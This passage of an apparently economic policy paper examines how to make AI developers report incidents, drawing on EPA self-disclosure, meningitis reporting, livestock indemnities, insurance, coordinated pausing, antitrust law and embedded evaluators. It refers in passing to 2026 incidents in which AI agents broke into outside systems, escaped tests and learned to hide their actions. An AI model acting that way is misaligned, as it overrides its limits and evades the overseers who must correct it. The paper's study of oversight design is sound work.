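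Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, examined which facilities reported their own violations under the audit policy. They linked data on these self-reports to facilities' enforcement histories and to state laws that gave immunity for violations a company disclosed. They then used statistical models to estimate how each factor related to a facility's likelihood of reporting itself.

Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity. Leniency therefore seems to add to the effect of enforcement. The study cannot show how well leniency would work without enforcement, because even facilities with immunity under state law remained subject to federal inspection. The link between enforcement and reporting may also be only partly causal, because inspectors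 tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those facilities may have more violations to report.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the finding about pressure. Once the state had the power to demand answers, the company admitted to far more losses of control than it had made public, even though it was offered no leniency. One case proves little, and OpenAI also resisted some of the state's questions.

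### A liability shield for cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or the flaw it used, if they follow the act's procedures. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Sharing with the federal government does not waive legal privilege, and regulators generally cannot use the information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities.

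The liability protection applies only to sharing information about a breach. A hospital cannot be held liable for telling other hospitals how hackers got in, but its patients can still sue it over their stolen records.

The act would probably cover part of what an AI developer learns. A description of the software flaw that an agent exploited would fit the definition of an indicator. An account of how the model learned to hide its actions, or of why nobody was watching the alerts, probably would not. Other developers would need that information most.

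The protection has also proved unreliable. Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026, after which it would need further extensions. A company's lawyers will hesitate to rely on protection that may lapse in the next budget dispute, especially since a lawsuit can come years after the report.

### Proposals for AI

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should share safety-critical information with governments, other developers and independent experts. They see fear of legal liability as one obstacle, and propose a safe harbour that would reduce that fear by limiting how others could use a report against the developer. They were writing before the break-ins of 2026, when most of the information at stake concerned what a model might be able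 to do. Protecting a developer's admission of a break-in may affect a victim's claim, whereas no one loses anything when the law protects a warning about a possible danger.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047, recommends a system for reporting incidents, but its proposed safe harbour would mainly protect outside researchers who test models. Companies' terms of service can expose these researchers to lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. Protecting them would make it more likely that someone discovers an incident the developer has not disclosed, which would give the developer more reason to report it first.

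Governments can also demand information from outside assessors, and protection from developers' lawsuits would not prevent this. The FTC plans to require information from METR as well as from the companies, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. A developer that expects an assessor's notes to reach a regulator may let the assessor see less.

Dario Amodei, whose company would benefit from a broad safe harbour, says ordinary liability should remain. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and dismisses talk of AI tools as if they were people.

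Lawsuits can also reveal information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's case could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI, because each side must hand over evidence during discovery. A safe harbour that ended such cases early would give up that evidence in return for the developer's own account. But discovery is slow, and a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private.

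### Victims and carelessness

Immunity could deprive victims of compensation and reward developers for carelessness. Suppose an agent being tested breaks into a small software company, which spends $3 million cleaning its systems and loses two customers. If the developer gained full immunity by sending a regulator a one-page report, the company would bear those losses even though it never agreed to take part in the test.

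However, a victim also needs to know that it has a claim. If Anthropic had stayed silent about its break-ins, the two victims that had noticed nothing would have kept their right to sue but probably never used it. A sensible safe harbour would therefore require the developer to tell the victims and would leave their claims intact.

To protect developers that report, a law could bar the use of their reports as evidence, while leaving them liable for whatever others can prove with other evidence. Or the government could reduce its own penalties for developers that report promptly and leave private lawsuits alone, much as the EPA does.

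The table applies these designs to the earlier invented example, in which a pause costs $300 million and the legal cost of reporting is $50 million. It assumes that $30 million of that legal cost is government penalties and $20 million is compensation, and that a ban on using the report as evidence would halve the legal cost. Each percentage is the chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper than silence.

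| Rule | If the report causes the pause | If the developer would pause anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85% | 40% |
| Nobody may use the report as evidence | 79% | 15% |
| Government waives its penalties for prompt reports | 77% | 10% |
| Full immunity | 72% | 0% |
| Government waives its penalties and adds $100 million for concealment | 62% | 5% |

When the report causes the pause, even full immunity makes little difference, because the pause costs six times as much as the lawsuits. When the developer would have paused anyway, the narrower designs have most of the effect of full immunity, and the victims keep their $20 million. Adding a penalty for concealment has a larger effect than full immunity in the first column and nearly as large an effect in the second.

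These designs also affect how careful a developer is. Suppose a better test enclosure costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a break-in from 10% to 4%. With no protection, the enclosure saves the developer $3 million in expected legal costs (6% of $50 million), so it is worth buying. If the developer reports every break-in and must still compensate victims, the saving falls to $1.2 million and the enclosure is still worth buying, but under full immunity there is no legal saving.

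If a developer expects a break-in to bring a $300 million pause, that pause gives it a much stronger reason to buy the enclosure than any of these legal costs do. The risk of carelessness is therefore greatest for incidents that barely interrupt the developer but seriously harm someone else. Kaplow and Shavell's solution, which is to charge those who report an amount equal to the penalty they would expect for staying silent, would preserve some of the incentive to take care here too.

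Both narrow designs have weaknesses. If only the report is protected, an investigator can use it to work out which logs to demand. If the protection extends to everything derived from the report, as the FAA's promise does, a developer could put its worst evidence in a report to keep it out of court. A law could limit this by keeping the original logs available to victims and investigators, whatever the report contains, and by denying protection to a developer that deletes them.

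A discount for prompt reports has the same weakness as SB 53's deadline, because a developer can investigate slowly and then claim it discovered the problem late. The rule could instead measure promptness from when a monitor raises a serious flag, and accept a short preliminary report that the developer can later correct or withdraw. The developer would then keep its discount even if the flag proved false, and would have less reason to wait until it was certain.

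## Can the cost of a pause be compensated or shared?

No scheme yet appears to repay AI developers for the losses a report causes. In other fields, health agencies already send vaccines to countries that report meningitis, and farm ministries pay farmers whose animals they kill to stop an outbreak. Insurers could also cover part of the cost of a pause, or rivals could pause at the same time so that the reporting developer doesn't fall behind. But compensation can make a developer less careful, and a shared pause makes a false alarm expensive for the whole industry.

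### Vaccines for countries that report

In the outbreak signalling model, medical help gives governments a reason to report outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues looked for this effect in meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Two policies changed the consequences of reporting during that period.

After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to have a meningitis vaccine from 1988. The vaccine cost $55, which was too expensive for many of them. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its own citizens.

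After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. Governments now had to report cases to get the vaccine.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each country's government reported any meningitis each year, and how that had changed from the year before. They compared the years before the Saudi rule (1980–87) with the years between the two policies (1989–95) and the years of vaccine supply (1997–2002). Their regression controlled for lasting differences between countries. They also ran it on measles, which neither policy covered.

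| Yearly change in the share of countries reporting, compared with 1980–87 | Under the Saudi rule | Under vaccine supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 points | +6.2 points |
| Measles | −1.6 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 points (weakly significant) | +6.6 points |

The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall, which is barely distinguishable from chance when measles is used as the comparison. Both changes were largest outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Countries in the belt had averaged more than four times as many cases as the others, so nobody would have believed a report of zero cases from them. Countries outside the belt could stay silent without arousing suspicion, and many of them stopped reporting after 1988 and started again once a report could bring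 vaccine.

Laxminarayan and colleagues acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove cause and effect. WHO standardised its reporting method when it began to supply vaccine, and the new method alone could have increased reports. They answer that a better method should have increased reports most inside the belt, whereas the rise was larger outside it. The number of real outbreaks may also have changed, although more vaccine should have reduced it. Because a single case counted as a report, the figures don't show whether governments reported quickly or fully.

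If the result carries over to AI, help would have the most effect on incidents that a developer could plausibly hide, such as deception inside a closed training run. But governments needed the vaccine and could not easily afford it, whereas frontier developers have more engineers and computing power than most of the organisations that might help them.

Help with an incident can also weaken the incentive to prevent one. Resources (2009) describes a related model in which countries that can easily control an outbreak do less to prevent one, much as banks that expect a bailout make riskier loans. A developer that could count on outside experts to clean up after a model escaped might spend less on containing models during tests.

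### Payments for culled livestock

When a contagious disease reaches a farm, the authorities may kill the whole herd and pay the farmer for the animals. This payment, called an indemnity, covers part or all of the loss that a report causes.

Gramig, Horan and Wolf explained in 2009 why it is hard to set the right payment for farmers who report infected animals. The government wants farmers to spend money on preventing disease and to report infections instead of quietly selling the animals, as some Dutch farmers admitted doing. It cannot fully observe how careful a farmer has been or, at first, whether the herd is infected. A larger payment makes reporting more attractive but gives the farmer less reason to prevent infection.

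In an invented example, a herd is worth $200,000. Prevention costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of infection from 10% to 5%. A farmer who hides an infection can sell the herd for 30% of its value, or $60,000. The indemnity is a share, s, of the herd's value.

The farmer reports if s is at least 30%, because the payment then matches the hidden sale. Prevention is worth buying if

5% × (1 − s) × $200,000 > $5,000

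which holds when s is below 50%. Any payment between 30% and 50% therefore secures both.

| Indemnity | Farmer's loss if the herd is infected | Average saving from prevention | What the farmer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $140,000, after a hidden sale | $7,000 | Prevents, but hides an infection |
| 40% | $120,000 | $6,000 | Prevents and reports |
| 80% | $40,000 | $2,000 | Reports, but does not prevent |

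If the hidden sale brought 60% of the herd's value, no single payment rate would encourage both prevention and reporting. The farmer would report only for a payment of at least 60%, and prevention would then save at most $4,000, too little to justify its cost. The government could instead pay 75%, but only to farmers who had taken precautions. A careful farmer would then expect to lose $7,500, including the cost of prevention, compared with $8,000 for a careless farmer, who could not claim and would sell an infected herd in secret. This would give farmers a small incentive to take precautions, but any who did not would still hide an infection.

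The United States has attached a condition of this kind to its compensation for bird flu. The Department of Agriculture has paid poultry farmers for flocks destroyed in the outbreaks that began in 2022, and some farms have had the disease more than once. Under a rule from the end of 2024, a large commercial farm that has had an outbreak can claim compensation for its new birds only if it passes an audit of its disease precautions before restocking.

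### An indemnity for a developer

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the hidden sale is staying silent about a flagged behaviour. In the earlier example, with a $300 million pause and a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs about $90 million on average and reporting costs $350 million. An indemnity of about $260 million for developers that report would make the two costs equal.

That is 87% of the cost of the pause, but it would not make the developer less careful. The developer would still lose $90 million for each incident it reported, which is what it expects to lose by hiding one. The better test enclosure from the earlier example would therefore still save it about $5.4 million (6% of $90 million). If the indemnity covered the full $350 million, the enclosure would save it nothing.

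Setting the amount would be much harder than it is for livestock, because a hen has a market price. The earlier estimates for a two-week delay at Anthropic ran from $2 million to $2.2 billion, and a developer making a claim would argue for the higher figure. The correct payment, like a discount for self-reporting, also depends on the chance of discovery, which the government would not know. With an 80% chance of discovery, the developer in the example needs only $19 million to prefer reporting, so a flat payment of $260 million would overpay it by $241 million.

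The government would also have to decide whether to pay for false alarms. If it paid only for confirmed incidents, a developer that paused early on weak evidence would risk bearing the whole cost, so it would wait for stronger evidence. If it paid for every pause, a developer could claim compensation for a pause it made for other reasons. Paying a lower rate for false alarms would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

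### Can a developer insure a pause?

Insurance would pass the cost to customers rather than taxpayers, but insurers are still working out how to cover ordinary losses from AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that, as of March, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was through existing policies, such as cyberattack and professional liability cover, that don't price the risk. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, think insurers could provide billions of dollars of explicit cover by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards.

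Frontier developers are especially hard to insure. Agents change so fast that past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Three companies supply the models in more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could also produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from faults in the underlying model for now. For catastrophes too large for private insurers, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers.

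The cover they describe pays for damage an agent does to the policyholder's own business or to other people. A voluntary pause is harder to insure because the policyholder decides when the loss happens. A developer whose new model was disappointing, or whose chips had arrived late, could stop work, cite a worrying flag and file a claim. Even an honest claim could be hard to classify. Anthropic gave both theft protection and better alignment as reasons for its November delay, and a policy might cover only one of them.

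Insurers cover some losses that customers choose to incur. Recall insurance pays manufacturers for withdrawing a dangerous product, and marine policies have long repaid shipowners for reasonable efforts to save a cargo. These policies generally require a real danger, so that customers can't claim for decisions they made for business reasons.

An insurance policy for pauses could pay only if an independent assessor agreed that the evidence justified stopping. The assessor would have to judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time, because otherwise no false alarm would be covered. The developer could also bear the cost of the first few days and a share of the rest. On those terms, a voluntary pause looks insurable in principle, but an insurer would need some record of how often pauses happen to set a price, and 2026 provides only a handful.

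The share an insurer covers would affect when a developer pauses. The table applies the earlier pausing rule to a $20 million pause and an incident that would cost the developer $40 million.

| What the insurer pays | Developer pauses if the chance that the flag is real exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| 80% of the pause | 10% |
| 80% of the developer's loss from an incident | Never pauses |
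| 80% of both | 50% |

With cover for pauses alone, the developer would stop over a flag with a 45% chance of being real, which it would otherwise ignore. With cover for incidents alone, a pause would cost the developer $20 million and an incident $8 million, so it would keep going even if it were certain the flag was real. An insurer that sells liability cover to AI developers therefore has a reason to pay for pauses as well, or to make stopping in defined circumstances a condition of the policy.

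Insurers could also learn of incidents that nobody else outside the company knows about. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, since an insurer has little reason to share what it learns with its competitors.

### A pause that rivals join

A developer would lose much less from a pause if its rivals stopped too. Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme for this in *Coordinated pausing* (2023).

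1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or manipulating people.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
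5. Developers resume work once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

In this scheme, a failed test rather than flagged behaviour triggers the pause, although Alaga and Schuett write that many of the same considerations apply to tests of alignment. Flagged behaviour would be a less definite trigger, because developers can agree on a pass mark before a test but might argue for weeks over whether a log shows misalignment or a faulty set-up. Alaga and Schuett also leave open how alike two models must be to count as similar.

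They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What binds developers | Who checks that they stop | Who lets them resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer | A single developer that carries on could cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers themselves | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
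| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | Legislation | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

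### False alarms in a shared pause

Suppose there are five developers, and pausing alone costs any one of them $300 million. Of that, $200 million is business that goes to the other four, $50 million to each. The remaining $100 million is a loss that no other developer gains, such as idle chips and work that customers never buy.

| | One developer pauses | All five pause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that reported | Loses $300 million | Loses $100 million |
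| Each of the others | Gains $50 million | Loses $100 million |
| All five together | Lose $100 million | Lose $500 million |

Sharing the pause cuts the reporter's loss by two-thirds. In the example used throughout, a company would expect to lose less by reporting than by staying silent once the chance of discovery passed 70% instead of 85%, assuming that rivals would also join a pause that followed a later discovery. But the five companies together would lose five times as much, whether the flag was real or false. If each company raised one false alarm a year, each would stop five times a year instead of once.

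Members of such a scheme would therefore want strong evidence before anyone could trigger a pause, and they might press one another not to report doubtful flags. Alaga and Schuett worry that a developer might trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold back its rivals if it is leading or to catch up if it has fallen behind. They also fear that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a justified warning.

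The extra cost of pausing every developer is easiest to defend when the other developers' models probably have the same fault. If one company leaves an internet connection open by mistake, its rivals have reason to check their own connections, which takes a day or two. A pause for all developers might be justified if a common training method teaches models to hide their actions.

Rivals could share the cost of a pause without pausing themselves. If each of the four paid the reporter the $50 million it had gained, the reporter would lose $100 million, the same as in a shared pause. But those gains would be difficult to measure, and a private agreement to pay a competitor while it stays out of the market would invite an antitrust case. A government could raise the money through a levy on all frontier developers, or the mutual insurer that Trout and colleagues suggest could include the cost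 in its premiums.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A promise by several AI companies to stop developing products looks much like an agreement to limit output.

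*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the legal risk of four kinds of pause. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because there is no agreement. A formal agreement carries the most. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. A law requiring developers to stop would remove most of the risk. The features that would make an agreement effective (clear commitments, verification and penalties for leaving) would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

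A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that followed a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would first have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

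In September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called some kinds of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, and the heads of the other companies replied approvingly the day it was published. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case also uses Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

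Developers face less antitrust risk when they only exchange warnings. The US antitrust agencies said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A developer could therefore probably tell its rivals how a model escaped, but should be careful about discussing whether they will all pause.

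Few officials or antitrust specialists want Congress to grant an exemption. According to Mondaq, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. A narrow plan, in which an auditor passes on warnings and each company decides for itself what to do, would be sensible to submit.

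As of early December 2026, no frontier developers appear to have a binding agreement to pause together. Several signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported on 2 December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic's pledge to slow down if its rivals verifiably do too is a unilateral offer.

Axios reports that Amodei's latest proposals to Congress include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Unlike a pause triggered by a report, this wait would apply to every company whether or not it had found a problem, so a developer that found one early in the period could report and investigate it without necessarily falling further behind.

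### Should the public pay very rich companies?

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News. The $260 million indemnity in the example is about 0.3% of that. Taxpayers could reasonably object to paying it to a company that built the model, chose how to test it and would have kept the profits if nothing had gone wrong. The comparison with livestock is weak here because a farmer does not create the virus that infects the herd.

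The best argument for paying developers that report is that other people may gain more than the payment costs. In the earlier example, a report let other companies and the public avoid $400 million of harm, which is more than the $260 million payment. But a government would also pay developers that would have reported anyway. If they made up half of those paid, each additional report would cost $520 million, more than the harm it avoided. Funding the payments with a levy on developers would answer the objection about fairness, since the industry would bear the cost, but it would not reduce the cost of each additional report.

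Help in kind is easier to justify, and some of it would cost the government little. Suppose a ten-week pause costs $300 million, with seven weeks spent on repairs and three waiting for a regulator's approval. If the regulator promised an answer within one week to any developer that had reported promptly, that developer would save $60 million without leaving any repair unfinished. The regulator would need enough qualified reviewers to keep the promise and would have to resist approving models simply to meet the deadline.

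Computing time is a less useful reward because a developer that has stopped training already has spare chips. Extra capacity would help mainly after the pause, when the developer could use it to train faster and catch up. Alaga and Schuett warn that a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause could catch regulators off guard, and extra chips would make such a jump more likely.

Technical help most resembles the vaccine in the meningitis study because it can reduce both the danger and the developer's loss. If outside specialists found the cause of an escape sooner and shortened the same pause by three weeks, the developer would save $90 million. Other developers may be the best source of this help because they may have seen the same behaviour in their own models, but they are also the companies the developer least wants to learn its training methods. Independent assessors such as METR could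 help instead, though investigators might demand their notes.

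## What keeps organisations in a monitoring scheme?

An organisation tends to stay in a monitoring scheme if leaving would harm it more than the scheme's findings do. Few American dairy farmers joined a voluntary scheme to test their milk for bird flu, and several airlines let their safety reporting programmes lapse. But every US nuclear operator belongs to an inspection body that the industry founded in 1979. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside them, and both have begun. Several of their agreements with evaluators last only weeks or months, though, and neither company appears to have given up the right to let them expire.

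### Why joining is easier than staying

A developer decides whether to let an evaluator in before it knows what the evaluator will find. In the earlier invented example, reporting an incident costs the developer $350 million, while staying silent costs about $90 million on average, given a 20% chance of discovery. If an embedded evaluator raised that chance to 90%, silence would cost $371 million on average. The developer would then report, and each incident would cost it about $260 million more than without the evaluator. Suppose also that having an evaluator is worth $50 million a year to the developer because customers and recruits trust it more.

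If the developer sees a 10% chance of one such incident in the coming year, letting an evaluator in has an expected cost of $26 million, which is less than the $50 million benefit. Once an incident has happened, the cost is $260 million and the benefit is unchanged, so the developer would rather end the arrangement if it can do so before the evaluator sees the logs. A scheme that members can leave freely therefore loses them after an incident, when it would be most useful.

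A penalty of more than $210 million for leaving would keep this developer in the scheme, but it would also discourage riskier developers from joining. A developer that saw a 25% chance of an incident would expect the evaluator to cost it $65 million, so it would refuse to join a scheme it couldn't leave.

A developer can stay in a scheme while cooperating less. It might withhold the records of one training run, or shorten the list of staff the evaluator may interview.

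### Dairy farms and bird flu

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle for the first time on 25 March 2024, in Texas and Kansas. A month later it ordered farmers to test lactating cows before moving them to another state, and laboratories to report positive results. Routine testing of herds remained voluntary. In June the USDA launched a programme in which farmers sent in weekly samples from their bulk milk tanks. After three negative weeks in a row, they could ship cows across state lines without testing them before each move.

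Of the roughly 25,000 licensed dairy herds in the United States, only a few dozen appear to have enrolled in the programme in its first few months. Its main reward only helped farmers who sent cows to other states. A positive test could bring quarantine and worry the companies that bought the milk. Most infected cows recovered within weeks, so a farmer could often wait out an outbreak without telling anyone. The USDA offered compensation for lost milk only to farmers with a confirmed infection, so they had to accept the other consequences of a positive test first.

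On 22 July 2024, Colorado became the first state to make regular testing compulsory when it ordered weekly tests of bulk milk at its licensed dairies. The tests soon found more infected herds. On 6 December, when the virus had reached about 700 herds nationally, the USDA ordered farms, milk hauliers and processors to supply raw milk on request. Officials could now sample a processing plant's silo, which holds milk from many farms, and trace an infection back to its source. In January 2025, they used silo samples from Nevada to find herds with a strain of the virus that nobody had previously found in cattle.

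Sampling from silos worked because individual farmers did not control them. The closest equivalents for AI are the cloud providers whose networks carry agents' traffic. Much of the traffic to the German wiki, for example, came from Microsoft's cloud. But misbehaviour inside a closed training run may leave no trace on those networks.

### Why airlines let their programmes lapse

Airlines run their own reporting programmes with the FAA, in addition to the scheme at NASA. American Airlines started one in 1994, and many others followed. A pilot reports a mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee tries to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it, such as retraining the pilot or rewriting a confusing procedure. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. Crimes and deliberate disregard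 for safety do not qualify.

Each programme depends on an agreement that the airline, the union or the FAA can end. Delta's pilot programme stopped in 2006 and American's in October 2008, and programmes at Comair and US Airways also stopped during those years. The main disputes were over discipline by the airlines, because the FAA's promise covered only its own penalties. Unions feared that managers would use reports against pilots, while managers did not want the programme to protect pilots from discipline they would otherwise have faced. Tense pay negotiations probably made agreement harder. Most of the programmes later returned under new terms.

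OpenAI has had a similar dispute over employees who work with outsiders. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, that the company recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. The stated reason was apparently that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Outsiders cannot judge whether the firings were justified, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

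### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Roughly every two years, it sends a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants to spend about two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, lists what they should improve and gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. The institute does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare.

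Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Nuclear plant operators accept monitoring partly because an accident at one plant would harm the others. After Three Mile Island, another serious accident might have ended nuclear power in the United States. Federal law also makes operators share the cost when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance of about $500 million. Every operator can then owe up to roughly $158 million for each reactor it owns.

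Peer pressure was not always enough to make a plant improve. The institute criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little improvement. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then condemned the owner's management in a letter in January 1988, and top executives left within months. Its criticism seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

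AI developers would find it harder than nuclear operators did to inspect one another. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing a control room to another company's engineers. An AI developer that let in a rival's engineers could reveal its training methods and lose customers. The harm from an incident is also spread less evenly among AI developers. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face brought federal scrutiny to Anthropic as well, but California sued only OpenAI, and some customers may have moved to its competitors.

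### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent organisations, rather than rivals, could inspect developers. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators report incidents, assess how a developer trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

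OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes informal trials with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. METR wanted formal commitments on access, because a company can withdraw informal access at any time.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement with employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table shows the main terms, with a dash for any that are not public.

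| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | Its own findings; Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow | Only what Anthropic approves |
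| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their controls | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | — |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and results | Its assessment, but no results about internal-only models |
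| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Some findings; most of the work is for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic is also testing models with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that partnership is at an early stage, and Faculty has more limited access and publication rights than METR.

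Some of these evaluators will see flags as well as confirmed incidents. OpenAI is giving Apollo Research access to selected flagged behaviours, and giving METR the monitoring records of its largest run. Both evaluators could look for flags that staff wrongly dismissed as false alarms. But as Mowshowitz notes, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. METR also proposed a broader alignment assessment than the one OpenAI agreed to.

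### What the evaluators cannot see

METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks). Otherwise, employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exception for privileged material could limit what the team sees after an incident if the company's lawyers run the investigation.

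OpenAI's terms are tighter. It can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

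That rule makes an evaluator much less useful to an employee who thinks managers are hiding something. For example, an engineer who knew about the German wiki could not have told an evaluator in confidence unless OpenAI had already approved the engineer. Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

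Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki posts, also objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show what staff knew about an incident and when. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams.

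### Who controls publication

In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. The companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposed remedies included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said the article did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

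The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted their secrets.

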